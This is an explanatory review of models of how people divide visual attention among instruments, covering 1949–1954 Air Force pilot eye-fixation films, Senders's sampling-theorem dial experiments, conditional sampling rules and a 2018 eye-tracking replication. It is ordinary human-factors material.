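# Models of how people divide attention among many information sources, from cockpit instruments to multiple uncrewed vehicles

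## Why a pilot or supervisor must look at one thing at a time

Models of visual sampling use mathematics to predict how often, and for how long, a person with several displays to watch will look at each one. Some also predict what the person will fail to notice while looking elsewhere. Engineers and psychologists began building these models in the 1950s for aircraft cockpits. The same ideas later reappeared in work on people who supervise several uncrewed vehicles at once.

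A pilot flying in cloud cannot see the ground. Separate dials show whether the wings are level and give the aircraft's heading, speed and height. Reading the heading can take most of a second, during which the airspeed can drop without the pilot seeing it. An operator in a ground station watching six drones, each with its own video picture and status panel, has much the same problem. The drones fly themselves most of the time, but one may lose its radio link while the operator is studying the picture from another.

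A *channel* is one source of information that a person must look at separately, such as the pilot's altimeter or the status panel of one drone. A *glance* is one visit of the eyes to a channel, from arrival to departure, and the *glance rate* is the number of glances at that channel per second. A pilot who looks at the altimeter six times a minute has a glance rate of 0.1 per second. If each glance lasts half a second, the average *revisit interval*, from the end of one glance to the start of the next, is 9.5 seconds. *Attentional load* is the fraction of a person's time that a channel needs:

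attentional load = glance rate × glance duration

For this altimeter that is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or five percent of the pilot's time.

A channel's *bandwidth*, W, is the highest frequency, in hertz, at which its signal varies. A needle whose fastest swing over and back takes two seconds has a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz, while a fuel gauge has a bandwidth close to zero. Theorists became interested in bandwidth because, under the sampling theorem, regular samples taken at least 2W times per second are enough to reconstruct a signal.

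A *missed event* is an event that required a response but ended, or passed its deadline, before the person noticed it. Suppose a low-battery warning leaves 30 seconds to order a drone home. An operator who first sees the warning after 40 seconds has missed the event, even if the warning is still on the screen. *Supervisory control* means that a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and intervenes when needed. A drone operator works this way, and so does a pilot once the autopilot is on.

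### Sharp vision and the single channel

The eye sees fine detail only with the fovea, a small area at the center of the retina. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) start from this fact in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA. If two dials are far enough apart, a person has to read one and then the other, and an observer can see the eyes move between them. Peripheral vision still picks up some information. Clement, Graham and Best (1967), who reanalyzed several sets of cockpit data for a military research program, thought some pilots may have noticed the turn indicator from the corner of the eye while looking at the instrument directly above it.

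Early theorists treated attention itself as a single channel that handles information in sequence, even when the eyes do not have to move. Senders and colleagues trace the idea to the astronomer Bessel. Astronomers of his time timed a star's crossing of a reference line by listening to a clock tick as they watched, and different observers made different constant errors. In 1822 Bessel suggested that a person perceives one impression almost immediately, but that a second one arriving through another sense causes a disturbance. Telford later found in a reaction-time experiment that when two stimuli came too close together, the second response was delayed by as much as 150 milliseconds. Welford explained this by proposing that the nervous system cannot organize two responses at the same time. Broadbent proposed a filter that lets one message through and briefly stores parts of the others, and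 concluded that switching between messages takes time.

Hebb disagreed, noting that people argue while driving and that both activities seem to require attention. He concluded that psychologists had exaggerated the unity of attention. Senders and colleagues answer that observers often mistake rapid alternation for simultaneity. That may be right, but it is hard to test, since fast enough alternation looks the same from outside as doing two things at once. They also admit that models like Broadbent's have a difficulty, because a filter must examine a message to some extent before rejecting it.

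The dispute matters less for dials or screens set well apart, because people have to look at them one at a time, whatever the brain can do. Theorists make a stronger assumption when they model how much people can handle rather than where they look. In *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) assume that the operator can attend to only one signal at a time, and they equate the probability of failure with the probability that two or more signals need attention at once. A person watching one source without distractions would catch nearly every event on it. With two unrelated sources, an event on one can come and go while the person is dealing with the other.

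### Filming pilots' eyes

The first large body of measurements came from the US Air Force. Between 1949 and 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts, with Richard Jones, John Milton and others at the Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, recorded how often and for how long pilots looked at each instrument during instrument flight. They wanted to use the results to lay out instrument panels.

In *Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots III*, Fitts, Jones and Milton (1949) studied 40 pilots flying ground-controlled approaches, in which a controller on the ground talks the pilot down by radio. The researchers fixed a mirror to the middle of the instrument panel of a twin-engine C-45 and filmed the reflection of the pilot's face at eight frames per second. A hood kept the pilot from seeing outside. Each pilot flew two approaches, and the camera ran for 30 seconds at about four and a half miles from touchdown and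 again at one and a half miles. Before each flight, the team photographed the pilot looking at each instrument in turn. Film readers later compared each frame with these photographs to identify which instrument the pilot was looking at.

They counted "fixation cycles". A fixation cycle is the time to move the eyes to an instrument plus the time spent looking at it, so it is slightly longer than a glance as defined above. The average pilot made 93 per minute, with a mean length of 0.67 seconds. The last column below is the product of the first two and gives the share of the pilot's time.

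| Instrument | Glances per minute | Seconds per glance | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional gyro (heading) | 33.3 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Gyro horizon (pitch and roll) | 20.6 | 0.56 | 19% |
| Airspeed indicator | 18.2 | 0.57 | 17% |
| Vertical speed indicator | 6.2 | 0.47 | 5% |
| Engine instruments, as a group | 2.6 | 0.88 | 4% |
| Altimeter | 4.7 | 0.39 | 3% |
| Turn and bank indicator | 3.2 | 0.36 | 2% |

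Pilots spent about 85 percent of the time looking at three instruments. They may have looked at the altimeter so little because a safety pilot was aboard and they worried less than usual about hitting the ground. Flying experience, which ranged from 700 to 5,000 hours, was not significantly related to how often or how long pilots looked at an instrument. Pilots also did not scan the panel in a fixed order, since their eyes moved between any two instruments about equally often in each direction.

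The shares add up to roughly 100 percent, as they would for any pilot on any flight, because the fixation cycle includes the time the eyes spend moving and so covers all of the pilot's time. The film therefore cannot show whether the pilots were overloaded or had time to spare. Clement and colleagues noticed that the average glance was longer in straight and level flight, the easiest condition, than in other maneuvers. They suggested that pilots with time to spare looked at each instrument for longer.

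*Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots, II* (Milton, Fitts and Jones, 1949) covered landings with a different aid, the instrument low approach system. The pilot follows radio beams using an additional instrument, the cross-pointer, whose two needles show how far the aircraft is from the correct path. According to Clement and colleagues, pilots looked at the cross-pointer more often and for longer than at anything else, about 0.8 seconds at a time. Most of the pilots had flown both kinds of approach, so Fitts and colleagues could compare them. With the cross-pointer in use, pilots glanced at every other instrument between one and five fewer times per minute, and over 90 percent of them made shorter glances at the heading and airspeed instruments. So the pilots made time for the cross-pointer by taking a little from each of the other instruments rather than giving up any one of them. The comparison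 is imperfect because in the other procedure a voice on the radio gave the guidance.

*Fixations During Day and Night GCA Approaches Using an Experimental Instrument Panel* (Milton, McIntosh and Cole, 1952), a later report in the series, repeated the ground-controlled approaches with 15 instructor pilots and a rearranged panel. The team lit the pilots' faces with infrared lamps to film at night. Two people read each film independently and agreed on about 90 percent of the frames, and on more than 99 percent after reviewing the doubtful ones together. The instructors averaged 99 glances per minute by day and 81 by night.

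### What a frequent glance means

The Air Force researchers took the frequency of glances at an instrument as a sign of its importance, and the length of each glance as a sign of how hard the instrument was to read. Senders and colleagues quote both interpretations in their 1969 report. Designers drew on the Air Force results when they put the most frequently viewed instruments in the middle of the standard cockpit panel.

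Some evidence supports the interpretation of duration. On the first approach, glances at the directional gyro lengthened from about 0.8 seconds at the far point to 1.0 second near the runway, while their number hardly changed. Fitts and colleagues reasoned that pilots close to landing try to hold their heading within tighter limits and so must read the dial more precisely. But the long glances at the engine instruments probably have another cause, since the researchers counted nine dials as one channel and a pilot may well have read more than one dial per glance. The longer glances in level flight also suggest that duration depends partly on how much time the pilot has.

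*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes a more serious objection to treating glance frequency as a measure of importance. The psychologist Neville Moray suggested that the Air Force pilots may have looked most at certain instruments because their needles moved fastest, and that importance had little to do with it. He had in mind later laboratory results in which the bandwidth of a dial predicted almost perfectly how often people looked at it. The reading on a fast-moving instrument goes out of date quickly, so a pilot who wants to know it has to look again soon. If Moray is right, a vital instrument that rarely changes will get few glances, and a designer who ranks instruments by glance rate will undervalue it.

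Separating the explanations would require instruments that are important but slow-moving, or fast-moving but unimportant, and a record of how each needle moved. The Air Force team filmed the pilots' eyes but did not record the instrument readings. As a result, Senders, who had a theory based on bandwidth by 1955, could not test it on the largest data set available.

Clement and colleagues tried to fill the gap by estimating the bandwidth of each instrument from the dynamics of the aircraft and of a pilot controlling it. They then compared these estimates with the old glance rates. Pilots' glance rates were three to four times the estimated bandwidth for the principal instruments, typically about twice for airspeed, and only about half for the turn and bank indicator in some maneuvers. Clement and colleagues concluded that the simple rule of glancing at slightly more than twice the bandwidth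 "does not hold water". Because the bandwidths were themselves estimates, this result weakens the simplest form of Moray's explanation but does not refute it.

Rearranging the panel changed how often pilots looked at some instruments in ways that importance and bandwidth don't easily explain. Pilots looked at the vertical speed indicator about 6 times a minute in the 1949 approaches and nearly 23 times a minute in the daytime approaches of 1952. The pilots were different people, but the task was the same, and it is hard to see why vertical speed should have become almost four times as important or its needle almost four times as fast. Clement and colleagues found a similar jump in level flight and attributed it to position, because on the new panel the indicator lay nearly between the gyro horizon and the directional gyro. The cross-pointer displayed no signal in routine maneuvers, so neither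 importance nor bandwidth can explain why pilots looked at it. They never did when it was at the left edge of the old panel, but after the researchers moved it to the center, pilots looked at it about as often as at the engine instruments, for around a quarter of a second each time.

### What people do and what they ought to do

The Air Force studies describe behavior. A descriptive model does the same mathematically, summarizing observed behavior in a way that predicts what similar people will do. A normative model calculates where and when someone should look to do the job best, given the task, the signals, the time each glance takes and the harm a missed event would do. Senders's "ideal observer", who looks at each dial just often enough to reconstruct its movement, is normative and can be calculated without watching a pilot.

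Researchers often use a normative model to predict behavior, assuming that well-trained people come close to the best strategy. When the prediction fails, people may be looking badly, or the model may be based on the wrong task. Senders and colleagues give an example of the second possibility. Someone who needs to know a signal's exact value at every moment should look at it quite differently from someone who only needs to know whether it is within limits, and most real operators have the second task.

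Confusing the two kinds of model can also mislead a designer. If pilots look often at the instruments in the middle of the panel partly because they are in the middle, putting the most-viewed instruments there will tend to produce glance rates that seem to justify the layout. Clement and colleagues gave this warning about the Air Force results, and Fitts and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the existing arrangement might have affected their data.

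The distinction matters most for attentional load. The observed shares of a pilot's time add up to 100 percent however hard the flight is. Only a normative calculation can give the shares that the instruments need, which may add up to 60 percent or 140 percent. If the total is above 100 percent, one person cannot keep up. Estimating fan-out, the number of vehicles or robots that one person can supervise, requires some calculation of this sort.

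## Senders's dial experiments and the sampling theorem

To calculate how much time a person needs to monitor a panel, we must know how often they have to read each instrument. John Senders, who led the 1966 NASA study, worked this out using the sampling theorem from communication engineering. In the 1950s he used the theorem to develop a formula for the load of a whole panel, and he tested part of the formula by filming students as they watched dials.

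### Sampling a sine wave

Imagine a needle that swings smoothly from side to side, taking two seconds to go over and back. A graph of its position against time is a sine wave with a frequency of 0.5 Hz. Someone who glances at it exactly every two seconds catches it at the same point of its swing each time and would conclude that it is not moving. Someone who glances every 1.5 seconds sees it move, but the readings fit a needle with a six-second swing equally well. Only when the glances come more than once a second do the readings rule out every other sine wave of 0.5 Hz or less. (At exactly once a second, every glance might happen to catch the needle at its midpoint.)

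The movement of a real needle is a mixture of many sine waves. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that if the mixture contains no frequency above W hertz, readings spaced 1/(2W) seconds apart determine it completely. With wider spacing, more than one such mixture fits the readings.

The theorem assumes exact readings at equal intervals. It also uses later readings to fill in the movement between two earlier ones, so it describes how to reconstruct a signal's past. A pilot has the somewhat different problem of knowing where the needle is now.

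Senders used the sampling theorem to set a glance rate. In *periodic sampling*, an observer looks at a channel at a fixed rate set by its bandwidth, regardless of its last reading.

### From one dial to a whole panel

Senders published the calculation of his ideal observer's load in 1964, and Senders and colleagues reprint it in their NASA report. Each dial has its own values of W, A and E:

- W is the bandwidth of the signal, in hertz.
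- A is the typical size of the needle's movement (its root-mean-square amplitude).
- E is the typical reading error that the task allows, in the same units as A.
- K is the time the observer needs to take in one bit of information, in seconds.
- C is a fixed time per glance, in seconds, for moving the eyes and for the shortest possible look.

The sampling theorem gives a glance rate of 2W. To find the length of each glance, Senders used another of Shannon's results, that a signal of this kind produces 2W log₂(A/E) bits per second if the observer may reproduce it with error E. At 2W glances per second, that is log₂(A/E) bits per glance. If the needle's typical movement is four times the allowed error, the observer has to take in two bits per glance.

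Two psychologists, Hick and Hyman, had found that people take longer to react to a stimulus the more information it carries, and that under some conditions the relationship is a straight line. Senders assumed that glances lengthen in the same way:

glance duration = K log₂(A/E) + C

Multiplying this by the glance rate gives the attentional load of one dial:

load = 2W × [K log₂(A/E) + C]

An ideal observer gains nothing by looking at a dial at a rate higher than 2W. The dial produces information at the same rate however often the observer looks, so the observer gets less from each glance, and every extra glance takes another C seconds.

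The load of a panel is the sum of the loads of its dials. Senders's rule for adding an instrument is therefore to add the new dial's load to the total for the existing ones. If the result is less than 1, meaning less than all of the observer's time, the panel can take the new dial.

Suppose K is 0.2 seconds per bit, a value that Senders and colleagues thought reasonable for this kind of task, and C is 0.1 seconds. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz and an A/E of 4 needs 0.4 glances per second of 0.5 seconds each, which takes 20 percent of the observer's time. Doubling the bandwidth would double the load to 40 percent. Halving the allowed error would add one bit, or 0.2 seconds, to each glance and raise the load only to 28 percent. If the existing panel takes 75 percent of the observer's time, the designer can add the original dial under the rule, but not the one that requires twice the accuracy.

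The sum does not account for conflicts between glances. Even when it is below 100 percent, the observer may need to look at two dials at the same moment.

### Four dials and six dials

Senders ran his first experiment in 1954 and 1955 and published the results in 1964. Eisma and colleagues describe the set-up. Five university students watched four meters whose needles moved irregularly, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day on 30 days, and Senders analyzed three minutes of film of their eyes from each hour. The glance rates fell close to a straight line:

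glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44W

The correlation between bandwidth and glance rate was 0.98, and the slope was close to the 2 that the theorem predicts. The students found roughly the right glance rates within a few hours but kept getting better at catching limit crossings for about 20 hours, so the task required more than knowing how often to look at each dial.

Senders and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1964 with six dials and five high school students. The fastest needle had a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz, and the other five had bandwidths of 0.32, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 Hz. The dials stood in two rows of three, six inches apart, or about 12 degrees at the viewing distance of 30 inches. Each dial ran from −50 to +50, and the students pressed a silent switch whenever a needle went beyond 40 on either side. They practiced for an hour a day on ten days before the filming. The researchers promised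 them bonuses for accuracy but handed them out at random, and never told the students how well they were doing.

A camera in the middle of the dials filmed each student's eyes at 12 frames per second for about 11 minutes. The researchers then went through the film, noting the frames on which each glance began and ended. Over four such experiments, which differed slightly in their signals, the fitted line was

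glance rate = 0.18 + 0.61W

This line is again almost perfectly straight, with a correlation of 0.99, and Eisma and colleagues found nearly the same line when they repeated the experiment with 86 people in 2018. But the slope is less than a third of the theoretical value. The students looked at the slow dials much more often than the theorem requires and at the fast ones less often.

### Movements between dials

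Senders also predicted how often the eyes would move from one dial to another from the glance rates alone. He assumed that each new look falls on a dial with a probability P equal to that dial's share of all looks, regardless of which dial the person looked at before. The probability of a movement between dials *a* and *b*, in either direction, is then 2PₐP_b.

Under this assumption, the next look sometimes falls on the same dial. The eyes do not move between these two looks, so they appear on film as one long glance. To predict the visible movements, Senders divided 2PₐP_b by the probability that a look is not a repeat, which is 1 minus the sum of P² over all the dials.

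In the four-dial experiment, glance rates of 2W would give the dials 53, 27, 13 and 7 percent of the looks. If the observer had no preferred order, about 38 percent of looks would be repeats, in which the observer looks at the same dial again. Of the visible movements from one dial to another, 46 percent would be between the two fastest dials and only 3 percent between the two slowest. Senders reported that the movements in this experiment fitted the theory particularly well.

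Senders and colleagues applied the same calculation to the Air Force films of pilots. It needs only the glance rates, so the lack of recorded instrument readings did not matter. The predictions were not exact, but the researchers judged that a panel designer would have drawn the same practical conclusions from them as from the measured eye movements. Frequent eye movements between two instruments are therefore weak evidence that pilots follow a deliberate scanning path, because pilots may just be looking at both instruments often.

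Choosing dials at random is incompatible with strictly periodic sampling. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) therefore lists a periodic model and a "random constrained" model separately. The slowest of the four dials would receive one look in 15, which at 2.4 looks per second averages one every 6.25 seconds, the rate the theorem requires. But with random choice, more than a third of the gaps would be longer than that, so the observer would be unable to reconstruct the signal.

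### How full was the students' time?

The bandwidths in each experiment add up to 1.20 Hz, so the theorem requires 2.4 glances per second. Senders and colleagues estimated that an average glance at such instruments takes 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement. Looking at the dials would therefore take 0.96 seconds of every second, a load of 96 percent. They chose the six bandwidths to produce an almost full load. By this estimate, a person can make at most 2.5 glances per second and can keep up with a total bandwidth of at most 1.25 Hz, however many dials it is spread over.

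The fitted lines imply quite different totals:

| | Calculation | Glances per second | Load at 0.4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling theorem | 2 × 1.20 | 2.40 | 96% |
| Four-dial line | 4 × 0.05 + 2.44 × 1.20 | 3.13 | 125% |
| Six-dial line | 6 × 0.18 + 0.61 × 1.20 | 1.81 | 72% |

A load of 125 percent is impossible, so either the glances in the first experiment averaged less than a third of a second or the rates include an allowance for unseen repeats. The second explanation seems likely because Senders and colleagues compare the four-dial slope directly with a six-dial slope that includes such an allowance. However, Eisma and colleagues describe the four-dial rates as observed.

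In the first six-dial experiment, the three students whose film was complete averaged 2.02 glances per second, each lasting nearly half a second. These glances took up 95 percent of their time, so the 72 percent does not mean that the students with six dials had time to spare. Some of these long glances may have been two looks at the same dial.

An accident showed that glance rates are a poor measure of load. While the researchers were filming another student, the signal to the fastest dial failed. The remaining five dials had a total bandwidth of 0.72 Hz, a load of about 58 percent. The student still made more than two glances per second at the working dials, spreading the extra glances fairly evenly among them. She looked at the failed dial 20 times in the first minute and not at all in the tenth.

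Adding up loads also assumes that the dials are unrelated. In another of the six-dial experiments, Senders and colleagues made one needle follow another with a correlation of 0.9. A student who knew this could have read one dial and largely inferred the other. Only one of the five students noticed, and the group spent just 7 percent less time on the two dials than the researchers expected for independent ones. The researchers warned that the result might not carry over to pilots, who know how the movements of an aircraft's instruments are related.

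### Why the six-dial line was flatter

Part of the difference comes from the repeats. If the students chose dials at random, the film would show a glance rate of 2W(1 − P) rather than 2W, and the loss is greatest for the fast dials. The third column below gives this rate for each of the six dials, and the last column gives the averages for the three students.

| Bandwidth (Hz) | Glances per second by the theorem | Glances per second expected on film | Glances per second measured |
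|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

A straight line through the expected rates has a slope of about 1.2, so even a perfect match with the theory would not have produced a slope of 2 on film. The measured rates for the four faster dials are fairly close to the expected ones, but the students looked at the slow 0.03 Hz dial almost four times as often as expected.

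Senders and colleagues made the allowance in the other direction, raising the measured rates to include the unseen repeats, and obtained a slope of 1.34. This result supports the theory less than it appears to, because they calculated each dial's share of looks from its bandwidth. Their calculation gives the fastest dial 40 percent of all looks, although it received only a quarter of the glances on film. Estimating the repeats from the measured rates instead gives a slope of about 1.0. The film cannot show whether any repeats happened.

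Senders and colleagues suggest that forgetting explains the extra glances at slow dials. The theorem allows almost 17 seconds between looks at the 0.03 Hz dial. In that time the student looks at the other dials about 30 times and may forget where the needle was. Forgetting adds to the uncertainty from the signal itself, so the student looks again sooner, in practice about every five seconds. The student has no spare time, so the extra glances leave less time for the fast dials. The four-dial experiment had no dial slower than 0.08 Hz, so forgetting could explain why its line was steeper.

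On the fast dials, the students may have read the needle's speed as well as its position. Each glance would then give two numbers instead of one, and by an extension of the sampling theorem, W glances per second would be enough. A student can see a fast needle move during a half-second glance but often cannot see a slow one move, so reading the needle's speed would reduce glances mainly at the fast dials. However, Eisma and colleagues point out that this cannot explain the difference between the two experiments, since the students with four dials could have read speed too.

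The signals may also have been too easy. Senders and colleagues had made them by adding sine waves, and the needles swung like pendulums. When they switched to filtered random noise with a slightly higher total bandwidth, the students said the task was much harder. They spent only about 0.5 percent of their time looking away from the dials, compared with about 5 percent before. The two fastest dials now received 91 and 99 percent of the glances expected on film, up from 86 and 93 percent. This small improvement is based on only two students, because the researchers had not yet analyzed the film of the other two. The slow dials still received far more glances than expected.

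All of these explanations assume that the students had learned how fast each needle tended to move, but they might simply have noticed movement from the corner of the eye. Senders tried to prevent this by spacing the dials widely and using fine pointers, but he had found in an earlier study that people could roughly read a dial 40 degrees from the line of sight. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, had 33 students watch six dials with the same bandwidths on a computer screen. In half of the one-minute trials, the students could see only a circle around the point they were looking at, just large enough for one dial. The slope fell from 0.47 with the whole screen visible to 0.095 with the circle.

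So most of the effect of bandwidth in that experiment depended on peripheral vision. But the students had almost no practice, and the fast dials changed places from one video to the next, so the students had little chance to learn which ones to watch. Senders's students practiced with the same signals for at least ten hours and may have relied more on what they had learned. A test with the circle after that much practice would help settle the question.

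### Checking limits instead of reconstructing signals

In 1966, Senders and his colleagues described a more basic problem with his experiments than the slope. His students only had to notice when a needle crossed a limit, a task known as check-reading, so they had no reason to reconstruct its movement as the ideal observer does. Senders and his colleagues also explained why the glance rates were still roughly proportional to bandwidth.

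The signals had equal power, so all the needles moved over about the same range. They also had the same limits and differed only in speed. A needle with a bandwidth of 0.32 Hz behaves like a recording of a 0.16 Hz needle played at double speed, and it drifts from the middle of the dial to the limit in half the time. If an observer can safely ignore the slow needle for four seconds, they can ignore the fast one equally safely for two. Any sensible way of checking the dials would therefore produce glance rates proportional to bandwidth, whether or not the observer follows the sampling theorem.

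This removes most of the support that the high correlations seemed to give. They show that the students' glances followed the speed of the needles. The sampling theorem predicts more specifically that the slope is 2, and only the four-dial experiment came close to that.

The same confusion spoiled the tests of glance duration. Senders and colleagues had planned to vary the allowed error, E, by moving the limits, but then realized that the position of a limit does not affect how accurately a person must read the needle. They considered having the students call out each reading to a set accuracy, but nobody can speak that fast. Instead, they removed most of the scale marks from two of four dials. The students thought they looked longer at those dials, but the film showed no difference. The term K log₂(A/E) in Senders's formula therefore remained untested, and any load calculated from the formula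 depends partly on an assumption.

If the needles had had different limits, bandwidth would not have predicted glance rate. Suppose two needles have the same bandwidth and range, and their positions follow a bell curve, as those of Senders's needles roughly did. A needle with limits one standard deviation from the middle spends 32 percent of its time beyond them, while one with limits at three standard deviations spends 0.3 percent. The sampling theorem gives the same glance rate for both, but someone who only has to catch the crossings can leave the second needle unchecked for much longer.

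## Looking again according to what was last seen

Senders's periodic observer waits the same amount of time before looking at a dial again, whether the needle was last in the middle or almost at the limit. Senders later called this observer a "simple and unrealistic model of human behaviour" (quoted in Eisma, 2021, *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*). The 1966 NASA report had already included an alternative, *conditional sampling*, in which the observer chooses when to look again based on the last reading and looks sooner if it was close to the limit.

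### How long a reading stays useful

A fresh reading predicts a needle's position well a moment later but poorly a minute later. The *autocorrelation* of a signal, ρ(τ), measures how quickly a reading stops being useful for prediction. It is the correlation between the signal at one moment and the same signal τ seconds later, taken over a long record. With no delay it is 1. Once it has fallen to 0, the old reading doesn't help in guessing where the needle is now. Autocorrelation falls faster for a fast needle than for a slow one.

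Jerome Elkind, who wrote this part of the report by Senders and colleagues, assumed that the needle's positions follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. In his model, the observer reads the position Y exactly but learns nothing about the needle's speed. The best guess of the needle's position τ seconds later is then ρ(τ)Y, which drifts from the last reading back towards the mean. The error in this guess has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²), which grows from zero to σ.

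The observer accepts a small risk that the needle is beyond the limit, L, and looks again when the risk reaches that level. On a bell curve, each level of risk corresponds to a number of standard deviations, n. For a risk of 1 percent, n is 2.33. The next glance is therefore due when

ρ(τ)Y + nσ√(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L

The left side is the best guess plus a safety margin, and the observer looks again when the two together reach the limit. If y and ℓ stand for the reading and the limit in standard deviations, the solution is

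ρ = [yℓ + n√(y² + n² − ℓ²)] / (y² + n²)

The autocorrelation curve then converts this value of ρ into the time the observer can wait before looking again. If the last reading was at the limit, the formula gives ρ = 1 and the observer has to look again immediately. If the last reading was at the mean and the limit is exactly n standard deviations away, ρ = 0 and the observer can wait until the old reading no longer helps predict the current one, because the needle is beyond the limit only the tolerated fraction of the time.

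### An example with filtered noise

Suppose the signal is random noise passed through a first-order filter, a simple smoothing circuit. Its autocorrelation at lag τ is e^(−τ/α), where α is the filter's time constant. The correlation drops to 0.37 after one time constant and to 0.05 after three.

In this example, the limit is 2 standard deviations above the mean and the tolerated risk is 1 percent. If the last reading was at the mean, the equation reduces to 2.33√(1 − ρ²) = 2, so ρ = 0.51. The correlation falls to this value after 0.67 time constants, when the next glance is due. If the last reading was 1 standard deviation towards the limit, ρ = 0.875 and the next glance is due after only 0.13 time constants. The table includes other readings, and its last column gives the times for a filter with a time constant of 10 seconds.

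| Last reading, in standard deviations towards the limit | Correlation when the next glance is due | Wait in time constants | Wait if α is 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 13.8 s |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 6.7 s |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 3.5 s |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.13 | 1.3 s |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 s |

No fixed schedule does as well. An observer who looks every 6.7 seconds runs a risk of about 4 percent after a reading 1 standard deviation towards the limit. One who looks every 1.3 seconds makes five times as many glances as necessary when the needle is near its mean. The last wait in the table is shorter than a typical glance, so the observer would keep looking at that dial.

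The sampling theorem gives no finite sampling rate, 2W, for this signal. A first-order filter weakens fast fluctuations without removing them, so the signal has no highest frequency.

The 1 percent is the chance that the needle is beyond the limit at the moment of the next glance, but the needle can also cross the limit and come back before then. A needle that has just reached the limit is more likely to be inside it than outside it a little later, because it tends to return towards its mean. The chance of at least one crossing is therefore more than twice as high, over 2 percent. The formula also covers only one limit, while Senders's students had one on each side of the dial, so they could not have relaxed as much as the first row suggests. Finally, the formula treats each dial separately, although several may need a glance at the same moment.

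### Other rules for the next glance

Elkind's rule gives the length of each wait, but he found no simple formula for how the waits are distributed. Mario Grignetti, who co-wrote the report, tried two rules with easier mathematics. In the first, the observer looks when the needle is most likely to be beyond the limit, which happens when ρ = Y/L. In the second, the observer looks when the risk reaches the level it would have without any previous reading, which gives ρ = 2LY/(L² + Y²). For readings below the mean, both rules let the observer wait until the autocorrelation has reached zero.

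In the example above, after a reading 1 standard deviation towards the limit, Grignetti's two rules give waits of 0.69 and 0.22 time constants, and Elkind's gives 0.13. All three rules make the observer return sooner after a reading near the limit than after one near the mean. How much sooner depends on the risk people accept, which Senders and his colleagues did not measure.

Another version in the report makes the required accuracy depend on the reading. If a slow signal has a small, fast ripple on top, the observer can ignore the ripple while the slow part is far from the limit, because the ripple cannot carry the needle over it. Near the limit, the observer has to look often enough to follow the ripple and read the dial more precisely. Senders and colleagues therefore expected observers to look longer at a reading near the limit and to look again sooner.

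### The 2018 replication

Senders and his colleagues could not check any of these rules, because their films showed where the students were looking but not how the needles were moving. In 2018, Eisma and colleagues recorded both. They showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six dials with the same bandwidths as Senders's, from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. An eye tracker measured the direction of their gaze 2,000 times per second.

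The task differed from Senders's. The dials were on a computer screen, and each had a single dashed threshold line instead of two fixed limits. The line was at a random angle and marked the pointer's average position. The students pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its line in either direction, which happened about once a second across all the dials. Their only practice was 20 seconds with one dial.

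The researchers fitted a line to the glance rates for each video in the order the students saw them. The line for the first was

glance rate = 0.21 + 0.61W

and for the last it was 0.19 + 0.68W. The average over all seven is about 0.20 + 0.64W, which is very close to Senders's six-dial line of 0.18 + 0.61W. It gives 0.22 glances per second at the slowest dial and 0.51 at the fastest.

This agreement is hard to reconcile with the periodic model. An observer who sets a glance rate by bandwidth first has to learn the bandwidths, and Senders had written of his theory, "No novices need apply." Yet novices produced nearly the same line as students with at least ten hours of practice. They also looked more at the fast dials within the first 15 seconds of a video, although the dials were arranged differently in each one. Learning made a small difference after that, as they looked less at some of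 the slow dials and more at the fastest one towards the end of each video.

#### Position and speed

In the new recordings, the students' attention depended on what the pointers were doing at each moment. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to be looking at it when the pointer was moving fast. When the pointers moved at about 40 degrees per second, the students spent about as much time on the slow dials as on the fast ones. Much of the extra attention that fast dials usually get therefore seems to come from how often their pointers are moving quickly.

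Eisma and colleagues concluded that people are conditional rather than periodic samplers. They are right that people are not periodic samplers, since a periodic observer would time glances without regard to the pointer's position. Their evidence for conditional sampling is less direct. Under Elkind's rule, the last reading determines when the observer looks again, but the researchers compared gaze with the pointer's position and speed at the same moment. A student could be looking at a pointer near the threshold because of what an earlier glance had shown, because the student had just noticed it from the corner of the eye, or because the student had seen it approaching the threshold and kept watching. A more direct test would plot each revisit interval against the reading at the end of the previous glance.

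The effect of speed fits Elkind's rule poorly, because the observer in his model does not know the speed. The students also do not seem to have been calculating risk. A pointer moving away from the threshold is less likely to cross it soon, but fast pointers attracted the students' gaze whichever way they were moving.

#### Layout

The researchers arranged the dials differently in each video to vary how far the eyes had to travel. For each arrangement, they calculated the total distance the eyes would cover in an hour if they moved from one threshold crossing to the next. The easiest layout had the two fastest dials in the middle of the screen, and the hardest had the two slowest there.

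| Layout, from easiest to hardest | Bandwidths of the two middle dials (Hz) | Fitted glance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 and 0.32 | 0.11 + 1.00W |
| 2 | 0.48 and 0.05 | 0.16 + 0.84W |
| 3 | 0.12 and 0.48 | 0.21 + 0.65W |
| 4 | 0.12 and 0.03 | 0.23 + 0.50W |
| 5 | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.26 + 0.38W |
| 6 | 0.32 and 0.03 | 0.18 + 0.66W |
| 7 | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.23 + 0.44W |

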